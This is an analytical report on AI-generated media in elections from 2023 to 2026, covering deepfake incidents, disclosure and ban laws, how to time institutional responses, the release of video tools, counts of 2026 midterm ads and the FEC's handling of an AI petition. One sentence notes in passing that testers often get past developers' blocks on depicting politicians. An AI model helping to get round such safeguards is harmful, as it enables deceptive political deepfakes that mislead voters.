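# How fast election institutions responded to AI-generated media, 2023 to 2026, and how fast the technology changed

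## Synthetic media in elections and how to time a response

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. For some years, people worried about deepfakes mostly as a threat to future elections. In 2022 and 2023, cheap tools for generating pictures and cloning voices became available to the general public. In 2024, India, South Korea, the European Union and the United States held elections, and Brazil elected its mayors.

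Election commissions, legislatures, courts and online platforms had to decide how to respond to AI-generated media before fixed election dates. Some adopted rules within weeks, while others were still discussing them after the votes had been counted. Courts have since suspended or struck down some of the rules that were adopted in time.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university lab that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated ads in the US midterm campaign by 11 October 2026, backed by $137 million in spending, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). Campaigns and outside groups spent $10 billion or more on advertising in total, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact cited in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026), so AI-generated ads still accounted for only a little over one per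 cent of spending.

### What the tools make, and what a campaign can do with it

Generative AI is software that learns statistical patterns from a lot of existing material and then produces new text, pictures, sound or video on request. The main deepfake techniques are swapping faces, animating a face, and creating a picture or voice from scratch. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, point out that making deepfakes once took professionals a lot of time and money, and that amateurs can now do it quickly and cheaply.

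Rules that apply only to AI do not cover "cheapfakes", which are recordings that someone has spliced, edited or taken out of context with ordinary software. Cheapfakes still outnumbered deepfakes in the 2024 elections, according to Bentzen's (2025) briefing for the European Parliament, *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*.

The legal meaning of "deepfake" can be wider than the one given above. The law firm Freshfields points out that the EU's AI Act also covers lifelike fakes of objects, places and events, so an invented picture of a burning polling station would count even with nobody recognisable in it. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) examines the blurry line under the Act between legitimately processing an image and manipulating it.

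The obvious use of synthetic media in a campaign is impersonation. In 2023 a deepfake video showed Maia Sandu, Moldova's pro-Western president, backing a pro-Russian party. Shortly before Slovakia's election that year, fake audio clips circulated in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss election fraud and raising the price of beer. Bentzen's briefing describes both fakes, which passed as real recordings. Some newer deepfakes are hardly disguised as real recordings. In a 2026 ad from the campaign of Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, a deepfake of the Democrat James Talarico sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis and ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. Dale Leal reports that the ad quotes remarks Talarico did once make but puts them into a scene that never happened. A notice that AI generated some of the video appears at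 the 20-second mark.

Deepfakes can also mislead people about voting itself, as a robocall with a cloned voice of President Joe Biden did in New Hampshire in January 2024. They can do this without using a politician's voice or face. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, researchers found dozens of TikTok accounts, tied to a Russian network, that posted almost nothing but AI-generated content. According to Bentzen, one of the messages was that the authorities would cancel the election.

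Politicians can also dismiss real recordings as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend". Doubt about real recordings can have large consequences. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months, seemed fake to them. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) says the video was real.

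Schiff and colleagues tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's real scandal from a written report or, in two of the experiments, from video. Some then read a statement in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake. After a written report, the statement raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology would have. After a video, it mostly had no effect. The video result is fairly reassuring, but the researchers first submitted the paper in April 2022, when viewers had much less reason to doubt what they saw. Rules on synthetic media do little about such false denials, because the recording is genuine and there is nothing to label or take down.

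### Who can act

An election commission supervises campaigns and, depending on the country, may write rules for campaign material, order its removal or fine a candidate. It usually has to rely on an existing statute for these powers, and if it doubts that the statute applies, it may spend a long time on that question alone. A communications regulator has authority over telephone networks and broadcasters. It can ban a type of call or require stations to announce that an ad contains AI-generated content, but it often has no authority over the internet.

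Legislatures can do more than either, because they can create offences, give candidates a right to sue, and decide who enforces the law. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, a depicted candidate can sue the ad's sponsor in most US states with such laws, while in California anyone can sue and in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

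Courts apply rules to particular videos, which they may order taken down, and decide whether the rules themselves are lawful. In Brazil, unusually, an electoral court also runs the elections and writes the regulations for them.

Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok don't need a law to act. Under their own terms of service, which they can change at any time, they can label a video, remove it or refuse an ad. In countries with no law on AI-generated media, platforms may provide the only response. Iraq had no rules on AI-generated content before its November 2025 election and relied on the platforms. Bentzen reports that in June 2025 Facebook's own oversight board criticised the company for neither labelling nor removing a viral deepfake recording in which Iraqi Kurdish politicians appeared to discuss rigging a vote.

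AI developers can act earliest, by refusing to generate a candidate's face or voice or by building a hidden mark into whatever their tools produce. Most of what they have done about elections has been voluntary, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026).

### Labels and bans

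Most of the rules are either disclosure rules, which allow synthetic media in a campaign if the sponsor labels it, or prohibitions, which ban certain synthetic media even if it is labeled.

Under California's AB 2355, political committees must add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, even with a disclaimer, when the person spreading them means to injure the candidate or influence the election. Both descriptions come from *Political Media*, WashU Law's survey of state statutes.

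In a current Michigan ad, a political action committee used AI to create a fake family photograph that includes the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed. The ad carries written and spoken notices that AI helped to make it. Such notices can be enough to make an ad lawful under a disclosure rule, but they would make no difference under a prohibition like Minnesota's.

American states that regulate AI in elections have mostly required labels. The R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 20 states with laws on AI in election communications, 18 of which required disclosure. It compares these labels to the "paid for by" lines that voters already know. By October 2026, Solender reports, 27 states required some form of disclosure and four prohibited certain political deepfakes.

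A label restricts speech less than a ban does, which matters in US courts. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked California's AB 2839, which went beyond labelling, on free-speech grounds. But Adam Kuckuk of the National Conference of State Legislatures told Vermont lawmakers in April 2025 that research had not clearly shown labels to work. Kuckuk (2025) added that their effects are small and depend on the wording, and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. If it does, campaigns have a reason to omit labels wherever the law permits. Republican-aligned ads in Georgia that show Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments carry no notice of AI use, and Georgia law does not require one.

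Many US state laws of both kinds apply only in a fixed pre-election window, typically the 60 to 120 days before the vote.

### Timing a response

In the same presentation, Kuckuk called it "fast" that 23 states had adopted such laws in a handful of years. Someone who had watched a fake of a candidate spread in the last week of a campaign might disagree. Both could be right, because the speed of a response depends on which events are chosen as its start and end.

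There are three sensible places to start the clock, which may be called triggers:

- The release of a tool, meaning the date on which the public could first use software able to make the kind of fake in question.
- The first incident, meaning the first documented fake of that kind in a campaign.
- A formal request, such as a petition that asks an institution to act.

The timing of a response can stop at any of four steps. The first is adoption, when an institution formally decides on a rule or policy. The second is when the rule comes into force and first binds anyone, which can be the same day or many months later. The third is first enforcement, meaning the first removal, order, fine or prosecution under the rule. The fourth is survival after challenge, when a court or a later government takes up the rule and either leaves it standing or reverses it by withdrawing, weakening or blocking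 it. Many rules are never challenged, so they have no date for this step.

Response time is then the date of the step minus the date of the trigger. In an invented example, a country votes on 1 October 2024. A voice-cloning tool goes on sale there on 1 March 2023. The first call faking a candidate's voice reaches voters on 1 June 2024, and a party petitions the election commission on 15 June. The commission adopts a ban on 15 August, which takes effect on 15 October. The first fine follows on 10 December, and a court upholds the ban on 1 April 2025.

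| Step | Days from tool release | Days from first incident | Days from formal request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 533 | 75 | 61 |
| In force | 594 | 136 | 122 |
| First enforcement | 650 | 192 | 178 |
| Survival after challenge | 762 | 304 | 290 |

The commission acted within 61 days of a request, but a critic could accurately say that voters went without protection for 594 days after the release of a tool anyone could buy. Time from a request mostly measures an institution's own procedure, while time from a tool's release also includes the months before anyone asked the institution to act.

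None of the triggers gives an exact starting date. Tools improve by degrees, so choosing a release date takes some judgement, and a "first" incident is only the first that somebody noticed and reported. Response times measured from a first incident can be negative, because rules sometimes come before the incident. California and Texas passed laws on political deepfakes before the 2020 US election, and Facebook and Twitter announced policies early that year, but Meneses found that malicious political deepfakes did not materialise in the campaign.

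The invented ban took effect two weeks after the election, which is a worse problem than any number in the table. In most fields of regulation, a two-week delay allows about two weeks of harm, but here it left the whole campaign uncovered. If the ban applies only in a pre-election window, it will bind nobody until the next election. If the commission had put the ban into force on the day of adoption, it would have covered the 47 days before the election. California came close to both outcomes in 2024. WashU Law lists AB 2839 as taking effect on 17 September, seven weeks before the presidential election, and AB 2355 on 1 January 2025, eight weeks after it. The court blocked AB 2839 within weeks of its taking effect.

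Enforcement has a much shorter deadline. Meneses quotes a security specialist who worried in 2019 about a deepfake released two or three days before a vote. In that case, even a rule that has been in force for a year is of little help if the first order to remove the video takes a week.

### The pacing problem

These measurements relate to an older and more general claim, which scholars call the pacing problem, that technology changes faster than the law and the institutions that govern it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave an early version in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that society can still control a technology while it is young but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are plain, control has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling,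 quotes the passage in full. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he was thinking mainly of nuclear power, pollution and the car. Larry Downes, an American writer on technology and business, turned the idea into a "law of disruption", which he set out at length in a 2009 book. Technology Liberation Front's *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011) quotes his law as "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The phrase "pacing problem" is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a volume that grew out of a project at Arizona State University. A chapter by Gary Marchant, a law professor there, argues that technology has been speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts have been slowing down.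 How far that is true, and whether slowness is always a fault, is in dispute.

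## How fast the tools changed and how fast campaigns took them up

Most of the tools that can make a campaign deepfake have a public release date, so it is fairly easy to build a timeline for the technology's side of the pacing problem. The table shows when ordinary users could first use each tool, in some cases months after the developer first demonstrated it.

| Public release | Tool | What it let an ordinary user do |
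|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | ElevenLabs voice cloning | Copy a voice from about a minute of recorded speech |
| March 2023 | Midjourney version 5 | Make near-photographic pictures of famous people from a written description |
| June 2023 | Runway Gen-2 | Turn a description into about four seconds of silent, visibly artificial video |
| June 2024 | Luma Dream Machine | Make five-second clips that could pass for film at a glance, still silent |
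| December 2024 | OpenAI's Sora | Make silent clips of up to 20 seconds |
| May 2025 | Google's Veo 3 | Make eight-second clips of people talking, with lips that match the words |
| August 2025 | Google's Nano Banana | Edit a photograph by typing instructions, while the person's face stays the same |
| February 2026 | ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 | Combine text, photographs, video clips and sound recordings in one request for a video |

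### From cloned voices to talking video

Cloned voices came first, and within days of ElevenLabs opening its service, users of the message board 4chan were sharing clips in which celebrities seemed to read out racist abuse. The Biden robocall followed a year later. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that a New Orleans street magician made the audio and said it took 20 minutes and cost $1.

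AI-generated pictures were good enough for campaigns to use by the spring of 2023. Days after Midjourney released version 5 of its image generator, fake photographs of police arresting Donald Trump spread across Twitter. On 25 April, about six weeks after the release, the Republican National Committee published an ad made from AI pictures of an imagined second Biden term.

Video tools took longer to reach the public. OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 but did not release it until 9 December, five weeks after the US presidential election. Other companies had released similar tools in the summer of 2024, but their clips were short and had no sound. When Americans voted that November, no widely available tool could turn a typed sentence into a convincing clip of a person talking. By the midterms of November 2026, such tools had been on sale for almost 18 months.

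Release dates make the change look more abrupt than it was. Lip-sync software had existed since about 2020, and in 2024 someone with enough patience could have combined it with a cloned voice to make a fake video. Developers also block some requests that involve politicians, so a campaign could not always use a new tool against an opponent as soon as it came out. However, testers have often got past these blocks.

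### How convincing, and how cheap

One way to measure the improvement is to test whether people can tell real from fake. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. In an online Microsoft quiz, about 12,500 people judged whether pictures were real and were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing.

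People in tests like these know they are looking for fakes. Voters scrolling through a feed get no such warning, so the scores may overstate how well they spot fakes. But voters often have clues that the tests leave out, such as who posted the clip and whether the candidate has denied it. The results are also soon out of date, because the public is using newer tools by the time researchers publish them.

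Leaderboards keep up better. Sites such as LMArena and Artificial Analysis ask visitors to choose the better of two pictures or clips that unnamed models made from the same prompt. They turn the votes into chess-style ratings, on which a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 64 per cent of comparisons between the two. But visitors vote for the result they prefer, and a beautiful clip can be an unconvincing forgery. A model can also come top even if it refuses to depict any politician.

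The price of AI video tools was hardly what held campaigns back after 2025. Google charged developers 75 cents for each second of Veo 3 video with sound in July 2025 and 40 cents from that September, a fall from $45 to $24 a minute in about two months. List prices leave out discarded attempts and editing, which can easily cost more than the footage. Even so, the sums are tiny by the standards of American campaigns. Spending averaged about $620,000 for each AI-made ad in the Wesleyan Media Project's October count. At $24 a minute, the footage for a 30-second ad costs $12, and a campaign that threw away 50 versions for every one it used would still spend only about $600.

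### What the 2024 audits counted

Tuquero's review appeared six weeks after the 2024 US election. It drew on PolitiFact's own fact-checks from the campaign and interviews with researchers, most of whom agreed that AI had mattered less than people had feared. Viral falsehoods about mail-in ballots and voting machines mostly took the form of text posts, or of pictures and videos taken out of context. The story that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets spread because Trump and his running mate repeated it, and the AI pictures came afterwards. Foreign operations often used actors rather than AI. In one such video, which analysts tied to a Russian network, a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run crash. The review is a work of journalism that doesn't measure how common AI fakes were, and fact-checkers tend to see only the fakes that spread widely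 enough to be worth checking.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Meta was describing its own platforms, and the figure excludes anything the fact-checkers did not review, including most private messages.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every entry in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. Half of the entries involved no intent to deceive. For the deceptive half, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring an impressionist, and judged that it would have been affordable. This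 is a good argument about a single fake, but a weaker one about a campaign that wants dozens within days. The database also included only cases that journalists had noticed, and counting cases gives a fake that reached millions of people the same weight as one that reached hundreds.

Researchers at Purdue University who keep their own database of political deepfakes found something similar. Most of their incidents were satire, according to Tuquero, and attempts to damage someone's reputation were the second most common.

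Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger number in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*. They ran automatic detectors over a large collection of posts about the US election, and the detectors classed 1.4 per cent of the texts and about 12 per cent of the images as AI-generated. A tenth of the accounts that shared AI images shared 80 per cent of those images.

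Both figures can be right, because Chen and colleagues' 12 per cent is a share of all the images in a political conversation, while Meta's under 1 per cent is a share of the falsehoods that fact-checkers had rated. An AI picture in a political conversation may be a joke, a decoration or a flattering portrait of a candidate. Together, the figures suggest that AI pictures were already common in 2024 but that few were falsehoods anyone thought worth rebutting. However, detectors can mistake real images for AI-generated ones and miss AI-generated ones, and Chen and colleagues did not study audio or video.

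In Europe, VICE (2024) reported, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's elections. The US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center reached a similar but milder conclusion in late September 2024, before the US election. It wrote that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence operations, partly because the people behind them still had to get around the tools' restrictions, avoid detection and find an audience.

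### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Two years later, the Wesleyan researchers were counting paid advertising instead. They had found less than $50,000 spent on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. Their running totals for 2026 follow.

| 2026 count | Ads | Spending | Ads with no AI disclaimer | Ads from Republican or allied sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% | 70% |
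| Published 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| Through 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 73% | 81% |

The May figures come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the September figures from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), which also reports that the ads had run in 34 states.

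The researchers found ads by following news reports about AI ads, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and having their own coders watch for visuals that looked generated. An ad that a coder flagged went on the list only after the team confirmed it. Estimates of the spending on each ad came from AdImpact.

All of these methods miss ads that use AI well and don't disclose it. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses less obvious uses. An ad from the race for governor of Maine, in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash, was easy to spot, but a generated crowd or a cleaned-up voice-over is not. The totals also leave out posts that nobody paid to promote, such as the picture of an apparently female James Talarico that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas posted on Facebook in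 June.

The count of 220 ads covers more than deepfakes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, points out that the AI-generated material in these ads can be anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness.

Some of the growth from May to the 164 ads listed in October probably reflects more searching, because in May the project's coders had only just started and had not caught up with the ads already on air. The share of labelled ads may have fallen for a similar reason, since a search for disclaimers finds the labelled ads first. But that can't easily explain the drop between September and October, when only about nine of the 56 ads added to the list carried a disclaimer, based on the published percentages. Some of the growth was real even in the spring, when 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the beginning of April.

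After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90 per cent of the ads. The multiple is so large mostly because the 2024 figure was close to zero. If the $187 million is comparable with the October total, advertisers spent more than a quarter of the money in roughly the last three weeks of the campaign.

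The ads vary a great deal. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, ran one in which an AI-generated Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, talks about taxes, abortion and data centers. As part of the joke, the fake Shapiro himself discloses that AI made the ad, then says he fast-tracked data centers after they gave him $5 million in political contributions. In New York, the campaign of the Republican Bruce Blakeman showed a Tooth Fairy who can no longer afford to pay children for their teeth under Governor Kathy Hochul. Solender describes both ads, and both fall under Wesleyan's subject, AI in campaign ads, but only the Shapiro ad is a deepfake, since nobody could mistake the Tooth Fairy ad for a recording of a real event.

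The conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads about Talarico online within several days in June. One shows him in a dress, singing a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, found that the ads had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by 22 June. Some distorted his real remarks. For example, Talarico had said the southern border should have a welcome mat and a lock on the door, but one ad left out the lock.

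### Were the 2024 warnings wrong or early?

People who warned about AI before the 2024 elections predicted that synthetic media would become common in campaigns, that some of it would fool voters about the candidates or about how to vote, and that this would affect results. The 2026 counts show that the first prediction came true, about two years late, but they don't settle whether the other two did.

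Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact in December 2024 that misleading voters had not required generative AI. This remains the best argument that the warnings were wrong, because however good the tools are, someone with a large following can spread a false story just by saying it.

Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, said that campaigns held back from making deepfakes in 2024 mainly because staff and consultants believed voters would punish a candidate for it. In Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), he described that belief as crumbling, which would suggest that campaigns are still at an early stage of using deepfakes. John Reid, a Republican running for lieutenant governor of Virginia in 2025, debated an AI version of his opponent after she declined to debate him. In New York, Andrew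 Cuomo's mayoral campaign posted a deepfake ad about Zohran Mamdani and then deleted it. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* recounts that during that autumn's government shutdown, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, grinning over the line "every day gets better for us". Harper's colleague Isabel Linzer thinks that Trump's own use of AI imagery as president has made the practice seem normal.

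Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, also attributes the delay to caution. He told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about ethics and about how their own voters will react, and that Republicans had less to fear because their voters view AI more favourably. The hesitation was already fading within the industry. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, the share of political professionals who use AI at work at least weekly rose from 59 to 83 per cent in a year, although much of that use is drafting scripts and fundraising emails.

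The Biden robocall fits this account fairly well. Anyone could have repeated it in 2024 for a dollar, but hardly anyone did. The consultant behind it faced a multimillion-dollar fine and criminal charges, which may have deterred others. Daniel Schiff of Purdue, one of the researchers behind the liar's-dividend experiments, believes that platform safeguards, state laws and public warnings all made a difference in 2024. If so, the warnings were partly why their predictions didn't come true. That is plausible but very hard to test, because there is no 2024 election without the warnings to compare against.

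Better tools must also explain some of the change. Ads in which an opponent talks to the camera became easy to make only in 2025. But the tools had been available for most of a year before the surge of spring 2026, and a shortage of elections in 2025 explains only part of the delay. How long campaigns waited seems to have depended on what they thought they could get away with.

Schiff saw no massive campaign in 2024 of the kind most feared in 2023, in which an anonymous fake misleads voters just before polling day. The typical AI ad of 2026 is instead a paid attack with its sponsor named on screen.

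### Votes and trust

There is little evidence that any of this changed votes. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that voters already receive more messages than they can take in during a campaign, and that it is unclear why a generated message would persuade them better than an authentic one. Weak or indirect effects are conceivable, and AI content might have more influence where few other messages circulate. That possibility matters for small local races, which also get the least attention from fact-checkers.

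Single campaigns prove very little about whether AI media helps or hurts a candidate. In Indonesia, the Golkar party made an AI video of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. His son-in-law, whom Golkar also backed, then won the presidency, but nothing in NPR's (2024) account shows that the video won him votes. Spencer Pratt, a former reality-television star, made AI videos a large part of his 2026 campaign for mayor of Los Angeles. Washington Monthly (2026) called the outcome a "pratfall" and suspected that AI ads make ordinary voters wary, but conceded that one mayoral race is too little to go on. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* offers a guess about the purpose of such videos: they spread among influencers who already like the candidate, and so may bring in followers and donations without persuading anybody who can vote in the city.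 By July 2026, Jackson (2026) was reporting mixed results for the candidates who had embraced AI.

Greenwood reports that in an October 2026 poll for the political consultants' foundation, 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Voters have also told pollsters for decades that they dislike negative advertising, but campaigns have kept buying it.

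Researchers' concern has mostly moved from votes to trust. Ridout worries that voters will decide they can't know what to believe and so will believe nothing. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. Schiff, who had been fairly reassuring about 2024, warned in The Express Tribune (2026) that the damage to the credibility of elections could be "supercharged". These are informed judgements, not measurements, and because trust was already falling, AI's effect would be hard to isolate.

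Some politicians have clearly exploited doubt about what is AI-generated. Trump wrongly claimed that AI had produced a montage of his gaffes and, later, a crowd of Harris supporters. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina in 2024, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible".

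Labels may add to the distrust. Kuckuk's point that a label can hurt the campaign that uses it, depending on the wording, fits an experiment reported by Marketplace (2024). People who saw Michigan's label, which uses the word "manipulated", mostly assumed it meant ordinary video editing, while Florida's label explicitly mentions artificial intelligence. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, a later study by the consultants' foundation found that a disclaimer made viewers more sceptical of an ad's message even when the ad contained no AI content. The foundation has an interest in the result because consultants would rather not have to use disclaimers, but the finding agrees with the earlier experiment. However, participants in such studies have been asked to watch the ad, and Jackson reports that outside the studies voters typically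 don't notice the labels at all.

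## The US Federal Election Commission and the petition on AI campaign ads

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US law on the financing of campaigns for president and Congress. In May 2023, three weeks after the Republican National Committee published its ad made from AI-generated images, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to confirm that an existing ban on fraud in campaigns covered deceptive AI ads. The commissioners answered 16 months later, seven weeks before the 2024 presidential election. They declined to write a regulation and issued non-binding guidance instead. The agency then lost so many members that it could not decide cases or write rules during the 2026 midterm campaign.

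| Date | Step | Days from first petition | Days from second petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Public Citizen files its first petition | 0 | |
| 22 June 2023 | Commissioners split 3–3 on inviting comments | 37 | |
| 13 July 2023 | Public Citizen files its second petition | 58 | 0 |
| 10 August 2023 | Commissioners vote 6–0 to invite comments | 86 | 28 |
| 16 October 2023 | Comment period closes | 153 | 95 |
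| 8 August 2024 | Three Republicans propose a refusal | 450 | 392 |
| 10 September 2024 | Two Democrats and two Republicans propose a compromise | 483 | 425 |
| 19 September 2024 | Commissioners refuse the petition and adopt guidance | 492 | 434 |
| 5 November 2024 | Presidential election | 539 | 481 |

### A tied vote on whether to ask the public

The FEC has six seats, and no party may hold more than three of them. Most major decisions need four votes, so neither party can make them alone.

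The June 2023 vote was only on a "notice of availability", a published invitation to comment on whether the agency should start writing a rule. Gersony (2023), in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*, reported that the commissioners split along party lines. A tie counts as a no, so the petition failed before the comment period could begin. Allen Dickerson, a Republican, said the FEC had power only over campaigns that falsely claim to act for another candidate or party, and that it had already asked Congress for more power. One of the three Democrats also doubted the agency's authority, but all three voted to hear from the public.

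On 13 July, several members of Congress told the FEC they were disappointed, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2023). Public Citizen filed its second petition the same day, naming the regulation it wanted changed and supplying the wording. This time all six commissioners voted to invite comments, although at least some of them still had reservations about the agency's authority at the August meeting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024).

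The FEC received more than 2,000 comments on the petition. Fifty-two members of Congress jointly urged the agency to use its existing power to apply the fraud ban to AI ads and to require disclaimers on them. Some commissioners, however, were waiting for Congress to give them more power.

### What the fraud law covers

The law at issue, 52 U.S.C. 30124, bans "fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority", which roughly means pretending to speak for somebody else's campaign. Its first part applies only to federal candidates and the people and organisations that work for them. They may not pretend to speak, write or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The second part applies to everyone but covers only fundraising. It bans asking for money while posing as a representative of a candidate or party.

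Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, reviewed past cases in his *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*. In one, the 2000 House campaign of Matta Tuchman, a California Republican, sent a letter that criticised the Democratic opponent and carried the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. Only very small print on the back flap of the envelope showed who had sent it. The FEC found reason to believe that this broke the law. The commissioners' explanation is dated April 2004, more than three years after the election.

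In a 1993 case, the FEC cleared a satirical mailer that attributed false statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real source. By that standard, a campaign can invent an opponent's words as long as the ad identifies its source. Cooksey concluded that a deepfake showing an opponent saying invented words is closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

Public Citizen read the same law differently. In *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, its co-president Robert Weissman argued that anyone who falsely puts words into a candidate's mouth is speaking "for" that candidate with intent to do damage, and that Congress meant to ban exactly this.

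The statute forbids candidates from misrepresenting themselves as acting for someone else. This wording favours Cooksey when an attack ad names its sponsor, because viewers know who is attacking even if they are wrong about whether the footage is real. Public Citizen's reading works better for an unsigned robocall in an opponent's cloned voice, because the caller is posing as the opponent.

Public Citizen's proposed regulation was also fairly modest, in effect a disclosure rule for campaigns. It would have applied the ban to candidates and their agents who used deliberately false AI content to misrepresent an opponent or a party, unless the ad clearly disclosed that AI had made the content and that the events were not real. Public Citizen acknowledged in its comments that the rule would not cover outside groups.

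The rule sought in the petition would not have covered many of the prominent AI ads of 2026. Citizens for Sanity, which made the ad showing James Talarico singing, is an outside group, so the rule would not have applied to it. The ads with the fake Josh Shapiro and the impoverished Tooth Fairy came from races for governor, where the FEC has no role. The rule would have applied to Ken Paxton's Senate campaign, but its ad carried a notice of AI use, and the FEC would have had to decide whether the notice was clear enough.

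### How the commissioners reached four votes

The FEC reached its decision 434 days after the second petition, and 339 of those days came after the comment period had closed. In August 2024 the three Republican commissioners proposed refusing the petition, but they needed a fourth vote. The agenda for the FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) shows that the commissioners put off the proposal on 15 and 29 August. On 28 August, Cooksey and the Democrat Dara Lindenbaum said they were working towards a "consensus resolution", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Election Officials to Decide on Rules for AI-Created Ads* (2024).

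On 10 September, two commissioners from each party proposed two drafts, one denying the petition and the other an interpretive rule on how existing law applies to AI. Together they had exactly the four votes required for approval. The commission approved both drafts 5–1 nine days later. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) identifies Vice Chair Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, as the only vote against the interpretive rule.

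*FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024) reports another vote at the same meeting, three to one with two abstentions, and describes it as a refusal to make new rules. Three votes are not enough to decide such a matter, so this was probably the Republicans' August draft falling one vote short.

The even split between the parties explains the delay better than the four-vote threshold does, since four votes is an ordinary majority when all six seats are filled. The split lets either side block a decision the other wants. It blocked the invitation to comment in June 2023, and a year later it forced the Republicans to negotiate over a refusal.

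However, the split probably did not change the outcome. The Congressional Research Service inferred from the September discussion that most commissioners believed they lacked the power to issue broader rules on AI. A seventh commissioner could have broken the ties, but the result might only have been an earlier refusal.

### Guidance in place of a regulation

A federal agency usually makes a regulation by publishing a proposal, taking comments on it and then adopting a final text that binds the public. An interpretive rule skips these steps because it only explains how the agency reads existing law. The FEC's interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024, 40 days before the election. By its own terms, it does not bind the Commission or the public, and it creates no rights or duties. The FEC adopted this guidance in 434 days,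 but no new regulation came into force.

Under the guidance, the fraud ban is "technology neutral", so a campaign that poses as its opponent breaks the law whether it uses AI, a forged signature or an altered document. In the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the commissioners gave the same reason for refusing the petition and wrote that they would apply the law to particular technologies case by case.

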